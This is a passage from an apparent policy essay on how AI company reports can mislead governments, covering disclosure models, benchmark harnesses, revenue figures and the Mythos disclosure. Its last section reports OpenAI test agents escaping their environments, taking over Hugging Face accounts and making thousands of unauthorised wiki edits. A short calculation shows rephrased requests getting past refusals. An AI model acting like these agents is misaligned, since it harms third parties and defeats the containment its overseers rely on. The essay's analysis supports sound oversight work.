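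Let *q* be the probability that Larch has a score, with all scores equally likely. Larch publishes scores above some level *x* and hides those below it. A silent Larch therefore either has no score, with probability 1 − *q* and an average of 1/2, or is hiding one, with probability *qx* and an average of *x*/2. The ministry's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qx*].

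If Larch's score is exactly *x*, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so this estimate must equal *x*. Rearranging gives

*qx*²/2 + (1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.

| Probability that Larch has a score (*q*) | Larch hides scores below (*x*) | Share of silences that hide a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

A company with a score of 0.3 would thus stay silent if the ministry thought there was an even chance that the company had run the test. If the ministry were 90 percent sure that it had, the ministry would estimate a silent company's score at 0.24, so the company would publish.

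This is a strong argument for compulsory testing. A law that requires a test but not publication still raises *q* and leads companies to disclose many results they would otherwise hide. This works only if the ministry knows that Larch ran the test, because *q* describes what the ministry believes. A public register that listed every test without its score would have much of the same effect.

As *q* rises, Larch discloses its worst scores last. Even at *q* = 0.9, it hides scores in the bottom quarter of the scale, including those that would justify emergency action. To learn of those scores, a government needs to require companies to report their results as well as to run the tests.

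Dye's model also takes the company's knowledge as given, but real companies decide what to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who must pay for information before passing it on. A sender who would withhold a fact has no reason to pay to learn it. In a worked example in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender gathers evidence only if gathering it costs little and the cost of certifying the result is neither too high nor too low.

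Very cheap certification can discourage a company from testing. If sceptical officials would force the company to disclose every result, good and bad news would cancel out on average, and the company would still have to pay for the test. A strict duty to disclose could therefore lead companies to test less unless the law also specifies what they must test.

### Asking someone else as well

A ministry could hear both sides, as courts do. If Larch and a competitor both held the full record of Larch's tests, Larch would publish the results that looked better than expected and the competitor would publish those that looked worse, so the ministry would learn nearly everything.

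Comparing informants' reports works less well when they offer only opinions. In some models of cheap talk, two experts who both know the truth can be led to reveal it fully, because the listener can compare what they say. Lu (2017) found that full revelation fails once the model allows for slight errors in what the experts observe, because a small disagreement could then be a lie or an honest mistake. Lu's results favour consulting people whose biases are small and opposite. Two AI companies that both want larger public budgets for AI are biased in the same direction, even if they compete fiercely for customers.

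Competitors also rarely hold the same evidence. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5, but not a model that Anthropic kept to itself. Kartik and colleagues study informants who each have their own partial evidence, and their results are less encouraging than the courtroom comparison. If neither disclosing nor concealing evidence carries any expense or penalty, each informant publishes exactly what it would have published alone. A second informant then gives the ministry more evidence but does not make the first more candid.

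This changes when disclosure is expensive, either because lawyers must review documents or because a report would give away trade secrets. Larch then publishes only if its score beats what the ministry would infer from silence by enough to justify the expense. If an outside laboratory is also going to report, Larch will expect the laboratory's evidence to move the ministry towards the truth anyway, so it may not publish. Each informant relies on the other and discloses less. Kartik and colleagues show that the listener can end up worse informed than with a single informant, even when the two have opposite interests.

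The effect reverses when concealment is expensive, for example because an investigator may find the hidden result and fine the company. Larch then gains less from hiding a bad score if the laboratory is likely to correct the ministry's impression, so each informant makes the other more forthcoming. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

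A government that wants competition among informants to work should therefore punish concealment. Making disclosure easier helps when there is one company, but it can backfire when there are several, because each may rely more on the others to disclose. The ministry must also ask who pays the outside laboratory, since an auditor that depends on Larch's money may not have an opposing interest.

### Reputation, liability and ignorance

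Some of the differences between AI companies and the informants in these models make the companies more believable. For example, a company that briefs the same officials every few months has a reputation to protect. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model a firm that can be *candid*, reporting all its news, or *sparing*, reporting only news above a certain level. Investors value a firm more if they think it is candid, because they worry less about what it may be hiding.

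But the same managers may find candour worthwhile at first and later abandon it. In the model, a firm can remain candid throughout if news is rare. The more often news arrives, the sooner a firm that starts out candid switches to sparing reports, because candour would require it to publish bad news more often. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski conclude that investors should look at managers' future incentives as well as their record. Frontier AI companies have news often, so an official should not assume that a company that was frank about its last model will be as frank about the next.

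Experts' concern for their reputation can also make their advice less precise. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) studies experts who mainly want to seem well informed. In the most informative outcome, they send at most two messages, which convey the direction of their information but not its strength. Such an adviser could credibly tell a minister that AI is progressing faster than expected, but not how much faster. This problem could affect independent academics as much as company staff.

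The law penalizes some false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which lying carries no penalty and models in which it is impossible. Company reports usually fall in between. A made-up test score could lead to a lawsuit if a former employee revealed it, while an optimistic opinion about risk would be much harder to challenge.

Small penalties for misreporting have little effect. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the penalty shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, where misreporting carries no penalty. The effect of penalties for silence also grows with their size. In Dye's example with *q* at 0.5, an expected fine that hurt Larch as much as losing a tenth of the scale would lower the score below which it hides its results from 0.41 to 0.32. A large fine that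 is rarely imposed has a small expected value.

Sometimes the company does not know the truth either. Its tests can miss an ability, and its managers may sincerely overrate their product. Officials cannot correct these errors by allowing for the company's motives. If the ministry knows that Larch wants to look safe, it can assume that an unreported score is bad, but it learns nothing about an ability that Larch tested for and missed. Compulsory testing helps only as far as the tests work, so having a second group test with different methods is useful even when the company is honest.

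### Which way a company leans

All the worked examples above assume that officials know what the company wants them to believe. This is obvious when someone is selling a car or a box of apples, but AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress.

A company may gain from exaggerating how capable its models are or how fast they are improving. Customers and investors pay for capability, and skilled staff want to work at the frontier. A government that expects rapid progress may buy more AI, approve data centres faster and worry more about falling behind other countries. That worry also gives American companies a reason to talk up Chinese competitors. Even a warning of danger can advertise a product, as Anthropic's news about Mythos did. Strict rules for dangerous models might also suit a large company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors.

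The same company may also gain from understating its progress. Alarming results can bring restrictions, as they did for Anthropic in June. They can also alert competitors to a promising method, frighten customers, or show in a later lawsuit that the company knew of a danger. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research may prefer not to say how well this works, because the answer would interest both its rivals and its regulators.

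These motives can affect different claims at the same time. A company often wants officials to believe that its model is both very capable and very safe. It may also want a defence ministry choosing a supplier to rate its model's hacking skills more highly than a regulator considering a ban does. Public reports help because the company has to give both readers the same account, whereas in private briefings it can emphasise different things to each.

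Evidence is much less useful to officials who do not know which way an informant is biased. Suppose the ministry knows that Larch has a capability score, but thinks Larch is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one. If the ministry estimates 0.5 when Larch reports nothing, a Larch that wants to impress will hide scores below 0.5, and a Larch that wants to reassure will hide scores above it. The hidden scores then average 0.5, so the ministry's estimate is correct on average and unravelling never starts. Larch hides half of all possible scores, even though *q* is 1. Compulsory reporting would help, but compulsory testing would not, because Larch already has a score.

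Dario Amodei's warning to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare shows how hard it can be to judge the direction of an informant's bias. A seller who admits a weakness to a customer is normally more believable, but officials could just as reasonably have read this warning as a bargaining position.

A company that wanted only to impress would always make the strongest claim, so its unverifiable statements would be worthless. But if too strong a claim might also bring a ban, the company will prefer an estimate below the maximum. Its rough statements can then be informative, as Larch's three messages were, provided that officials understand both motives well enough to tell how far its preferred estimate is from the truth.

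## How company reports can mislead

An *industry-supplied report* is any company statement about AI that officials may rely on. System cards are the fullest examples, but the term also covers a score in a launch announcement, a supplier's answers to a city's questionnaire and a chief executive's forecast. In theory, a company that fears the penalty for lying in one will leave out bad news instead.

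Such a report can mislead in six ways. The table illustrates them with Larch, the hypothetical company whose model completed 6 of 50 hospital break-in exercises with its safeguards on and 31 with them off.

| Way of misleading | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | Larch reports that the model completed 6 exercises with its safeguards off |
| Chosen test | Larch replaces the exercises with a written quiz on hacking, which the model fails |
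| Favourable conditions | Larch gives the model ten minutes per exercise, though a criminal could let it run for a week |
| Omitted result | Larch reports the 6 and leaves out the 31 |
| Changed definition | Larch stops counting a break-in unless the model also copies patient records |
| Forecast treated as a finding | Larch predicts that its next model will be safer, and the ministry records that it is |

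Larch lies only when it makes the false statement, so a law against lying would not cover most of the practices in the table. But honest companies also have to choose tests, conditions and definitions, and two companies may choose differently for good reasons. Whether a real report was misleading depends largely on what the company disclosed about its choices.

False statements are the hardest of the six to document, because someone has to show that the claim was wrong. To call it a lie, they must also show that the company knew. Anthropic's misstatement of the risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is unlikely to have been a lie, since it made the company look worse. A report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue about $20 billion too high is a stronger candidate, but accounts conflict on whether the figure came from OpenAI.

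### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, designed so that people can solve all of them. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that connects it to the game and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

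OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI led with the higher score and declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. But ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

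An official could easily compare the older model's score on the standard harness with the newer model's score on the adapted one and see a gain of 37 points, most of it due to the harness. When both models used the standard harness, the gain was 7.6 points. When both used the adapted harness, it was only 0.1, because the older model was already close to the maximum score.

OpenAI had complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup before GPT-6 came out. In July an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent with that setup because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company turned on settings that keep the model's reasoning and condense old material. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model.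 According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Both arguments are sound, and which score an official should use depends on the decision. A ministry choosing between suppliers needs scores from the same harness. A security agency estimating what criminals could do with a model should look at scores from the best harness available, because criminals will use it too. Strands Agents, a software project that makes its own harness, says it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. The project has a product to promote, but the result suggests that a model with a poor standard score can be far more capable than it looks.

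The test conditions that favour a company can therefore depend on whether it is writing a sales brochure or a safety report. A company that wants to impress will use a strong harness, but a weak one serves it better when it wants to reassure a regulator that its model cannot hack. The low score will also make the company look modest and careful.

### A coding test that stopped working

For about a year and a half, companies commonly reported their models' programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older one, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems.

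On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which came from an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a model that solved the problem with a function of another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not specified in the problem descriptions.

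The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. Because the problems and their solutions are public, they can easily end up in companies' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or the original programmers' solutions, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated one programmer's comment word for word.

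Bad tests make a model look less able than it is, while remembered answers make it look more able. The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass these only by having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so any large further gain would probably have come from remembered answers.

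This matters for judging the pace of AI as well as its level. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9 percent. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An official could have concluded that progress in programming had nearly stalled or that it was extremely fast, depending on which benchmark they looked at.

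OpenAI then audited the second benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts its recommendation. Models were passing 80 percent of the tasks when only about 70 percent were sound, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

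A company could exploit such faults by choosing whichever benchmark suits its message. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did so here, and the faulty tests had lowered its own scores along with everyone else's. But OpenAI also uses coding results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and it acknowledges that bad evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Officials who trusted the scores before the audits would have made the same mistake as the company.

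### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

Officials may use business spending on AI to judge how quickly businesses are adopting it. AI companies usually publicise *annualised revenue*, which projects recent sales over a whole year. On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put the figure for the end of September at close to $50 billion. A minister using the earlier figure would have overstated OpenAI's sales by about 40 percent.

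*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. According to Mills's sources, the $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

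A recalculated figure of this kind can be useful if it comes with an explanation. Axios' September report gave none, although *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), which Axios had published earlier that month, described the two methods. Including that description would have prevented the confusion.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, describes conflicting accounts of who produced the number. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event. A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

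If The Information is right, the investor may have made an honest mistake by applying a correct growth rate to the wrong starting figure. News reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70 percent to $40 billion gives $68 billion. But much of that growth had already happened by August. The August figure also included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. In that case, the accounting difference would not be the whole explanation.

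On 9 October the same number appeared as a forecast, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year. At the end of November annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Someone who had seen only "OpenAI" and "$70 billion" in headlines could have mistaken the forecast for confirmation of the earlier report.

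### What suppliers leave out

A government that buys AI can ask every supplier the same questions, which should make omissions easier to see. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has suppliers complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, testing and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained, and settled disagreements by discussion.

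Suppliers were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score on this. They gave far less information about how the products were made and how well they worked. Twenty-two received the lowest score for their information on training data. One wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance.

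The figures suppliers reported were not always useful. One supplier reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test, and no supplier gave results from a public dataset. Another supplier reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, but a city would also want to know how often the reports were wrong.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register, and suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some also worried about revealing information to competitors. Officials did not always press for detail, and one said it mattered whether the product solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that suppliers have answered the questions, leaving each city to judge the answers.

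Kuehnert and colleagues did not check whether the suppliers' claims were true, so the study is evidence that suppliers left information out, not that they lied. The suppliers interviewed were also small, with at most 200 employees, and sold products such as chatbots for residents, so their habits may differ from those of a frontier company with a large safety team. But the study shows that a standard form achieves little if suppliers can decide what counts as an answer. A question about the number of errors, the number of attempts and the source of the test cases would be much harder to answer with a slogan.

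Suppliers sometimes gave more detailed answers later. One city official recalled a supplier that answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a trap. This is a reason to hold private follow-up conversations, even though outsiders cannot check them. A city could use them to find out what is missing and then ask for it in writing.

System cards contain many more test results than these FactSheets. Their omissions are more often details of how a company built its model, which leading developers increasingly keep secret, and tests that the company never ran. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the consultancy Booz Allen, says that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen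 sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but a simple calculation supports Syphard's point about wording.

Suppose a system card correctly reports that a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. A criminal can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each new wording independently has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. A reader who knows only the average refusal rate cannot tell how likely repeated attempts are to succeed, and might reasonably but wrongly think the model is safe.

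Curi adds that some of today's tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, grew out of efforts to market new models. A benchmark designed to show off what a model can do may be a poor guide to what it does when something goes wrong. As in Dye's model, readers of a card also cannot tell whether a missing result means a bad score or a test that nobody ran.

### An executive's forecast becomes official

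In a May 2025 speech on the EU's next long-term budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated the current one, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She gave no source and did not explain what approaching human reasoning would involve.

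The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence under freedom-of-information rules. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission eventually supplied the sources and quotations behind the line. According to the campaign group, they were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. If that was all the evidence, the Commission based its expectation entirely on the predictions of three executives with products to sell.

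More than 70 scientists, and later more than 200, signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson's claim is more cautious than the one in the speech and much easier to defend with published evidence.

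The executives' forecast has nevertheless proved more accurate than the scientists who wrote the letter expected. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra later needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels. It is still debatable whether this amounts to human reasoning, but 2026 was a far better guess than 2050. The executives had a financial interest in the forecast, but they had also seen more of their companies' research than the scientists had.

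The Commission was wrong to present a forecast as its own expectation without saying where it came from. Listeners did not know that the source was company executives, so they could not weigh the executives' knowledge against their interests. The Commission could have said, just as briefly, "The heads of three AI companies expect this next year," and then added what researchers outside those companies expected.

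The forecast probably added little to von der Leyen's argument for a more flexible budget. She wanted flexibility because 90 percent of the existing budget was allocated in advance, and she said that nobody could predict where innovation would lead. That reasoning works just as well if AI progress is merely uncertain. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) see a wider influence. They point out that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and they connect such beliefs with the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity. They show that the executives' language reached official policy, but not that the EU would have planned fewer data centres without it, which the argument's fifth premise requires.

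### Bad news that companies volunteer

Companies also publish much that a purely self-interested company would leave out. OpenAI exposed the faults in a benchmark it had created, then withdrew its recommendation of the replacement. In September 2026 it disclosed six new safety incidents and proposed a system for reporting such incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Anthropic's warning about Mythos is another example.

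Outsiders have confirmed some of these claims, so an official who dismissed everything companies say about themselves would sometimes be wrong. The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed the warning about Mythos, at least for weakly defended networks. ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra supported OpenAI's complaint that the choice of harness could greatly lower a model's score.

Some of this candour carried little risk for the companies. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified affected every company's scores, and OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 made its own models look better. Reports of safety incidents are more convincing evidence of honesty because they can lead to lawsuits and new rules. But these reports remain voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

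The third premise, that companies' interests make their reports distorted or incomplete, is therefore only partly right. Incomplete reports are common, at least among the suppliers that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, and the suppliers themselves gave marketing as one reason. Distortion is harder to blame on companies' interests. Programmers wrote the faulty coding tests for other purposes, and an investor may have produced the $70 billion figure. Officials who look only for signs of self-interest will miss errors like these.

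Companies may be most candid when concealing something could cost them money. A company selling shares has good reason to mention every serious risk, because investors can sue over one it concealed. Axios reported that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, warned investors that its technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity.

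## What companies know and governments are not told

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company the ultimatum that led to its ban from federal agencies. It is unclear whether he or President Trump knew about the new model. If they didn't, they could not have weighed what the government would lose by banning the company. By April, several agencies were asking for access to Mythos.

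The *visibility gap*, a form of *information asymmetry*, is the difference between what a company knows about its systems and what a government knows about them at the same date. The date matters because a government may eventually learn everything, but too late. The gap does not include dangerous abilities that the company's own tests miss, since neither the company nor the government knows about them.

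### Why internal use leaves no trace outside

Kwon and Casper point out that when only a company's staff use a model, the company keeps learning about it, but regulators have no customer complaints or outside tests to learn from. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos found no reason to withhold the model from staff, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

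The model that a company's staff use may also differ from the one a government eventually tests. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. A government could test the public version correctly and still know little about the internal one.

Internal models can also change faster than released ones. Customers want a product to stay the same between releases, but a company can retrain an internal model on its own code, connect it to other models or split it into variants at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, although no single change was big enough to require a report under the company's own criteria.

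A government could demand the missing facts, but Kwon and Casper point out that it may need some of those facts to establish its authority to demand them. A regulator normally establishes its authority over an activity, then demands information, then checks for violations. But its authority over an internal model may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it.

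The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also forbid deploying a model that does not comply with its rules, but it counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law with an internal model for years unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

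The problem is less serious for famous companies, because every regulator knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. A compulsory register of developers, like the one New York's new law creates, can identify others. But a register of companies does not list their models. An official who had never heard of Mythos could not have asked for its hacking scores in early March. If the law allowed it, officials could avoid this difficulty by routinely asking companies, "What is the most capable model your staff use, and when did they start using it?"

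### How news of Mythos got out

The public first heard about Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement that described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error, closed access to the files and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

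Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A company official later said that informing the government early had been "a priority from the start", according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. Neither article gives the date of the first briefing, so officials may have heard about Mythos before its launch to staff or as much as 33 days after it.

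On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and a programme for using it in cyber defence, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find flaws in important software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks, so some private companies had first-hand experience of Mythos while the officials responsible for national cyber defence had, at most, a briefing.

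Government bodies differed greatly in what they could learn for themselves that month. CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, had been briefed but had no access to the model, Axios reported. The European Commission was in talks with Anthropic, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

| Government body | What it had in April 2026 |
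|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | The model, in use |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, for testing |
| CAISI | A briefing and, reportedly, the model for testing |
| US Treasury | Negotiations for access |
| CISA | A briefing |
| European Commission | Talks with the company |

CISA's position was awkward because banks and power companies look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first. Anthropic controlled access to Mythos, but the government was partly responsible for its own lack of information. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) noted that the government was also in the middle of its dispute with Anthropic. It is unclear how hard CISA tried to get access.

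State officials had less direct access to the evidence. On 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) warned the public about Mythos in a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). The bulletin described Mythos as an "in-development model" and attributed the description to the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was citing Anthropic and was a partner in its programme.

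Some people suspected the warnings were advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington*. The companies with access had signed nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders had little evidence to judge the warnings by. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and OpenAI offered its own hacking model to selected users the same month. David Sacks, who often criticises Anthropic, said on a podcast that this warning was "more on the real side".

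Better evidence came from people who had used the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos's help. Its technology chief wrote that any one of them would have been a red alert a year earlier. Together with the British test results, this is enough to reject the idea that Anthropic had invented the danger. It does not show that Mythos was unique, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said other companies would have similar systems within a few months.

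Anthropic also partly solved the problem of proving claims that it could not safely publish. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, but publishing the unrepaired ones would have helped criminals. For many of these, it published a *cryptographic hash* of its description of the flaw, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can check it against the hash and confirm that the company had written it by April.

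Companies could do the same with test results. If Larch, the hypothetical company with the hospital hacking tests, sent a ministry the hash of each result on the day of the test, it could not later change a result or deny having had it. The ministry would also learn how many results Larch had registered, but not whether Larch had left any out.

The government moved quickly once it had been warned. Officials called in the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement. The White House put its Office of the National Cyber Director in charge of the response and drew on the expertise of the NSA's hackers. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was briefing senior White House officials. By 2 June Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, after consulting the government among others, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Ten days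 later the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using the next version.

### What OpenAI knew about its agents, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For about a week, OpenAI knew less about the attack than Hugging Face did.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, made these dates public (Fortune, 2026). On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

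According to a Reuters investigation that Paganini (2026) summarised in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, OpenAI staff found evidence in company logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July that their agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's similar account, which Willison set out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company identified an attack on its internal systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

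OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is compatible with the Reuters account, since staff did find strange activity in OpenAI's systems. But a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack, when Hugging Face had stopped it and the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

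The announcement came quickly, about a day after OpenAI understood what had happened. The history behind the attack took much longer to emerge. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating, and that on 5 August two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May. Three weeks later OpenAI published a technical report. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

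A mid-September Reuters article, republished by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for weaknesses as early as May. From the July announcement alone, an official would have known of only one accident during one test. By September, the official could see a series of related incidents over about two months, which is a better reason to inspect how a company runs all its tests.

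The public learned about one of the other incidents only because outsiders found it. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June but, as far as public accounts show, did not alert OpenAI. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They published their findings on 4 September. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

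Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the lawyers. But OpenAI's denial did not address the claim that officials had known for weeks.

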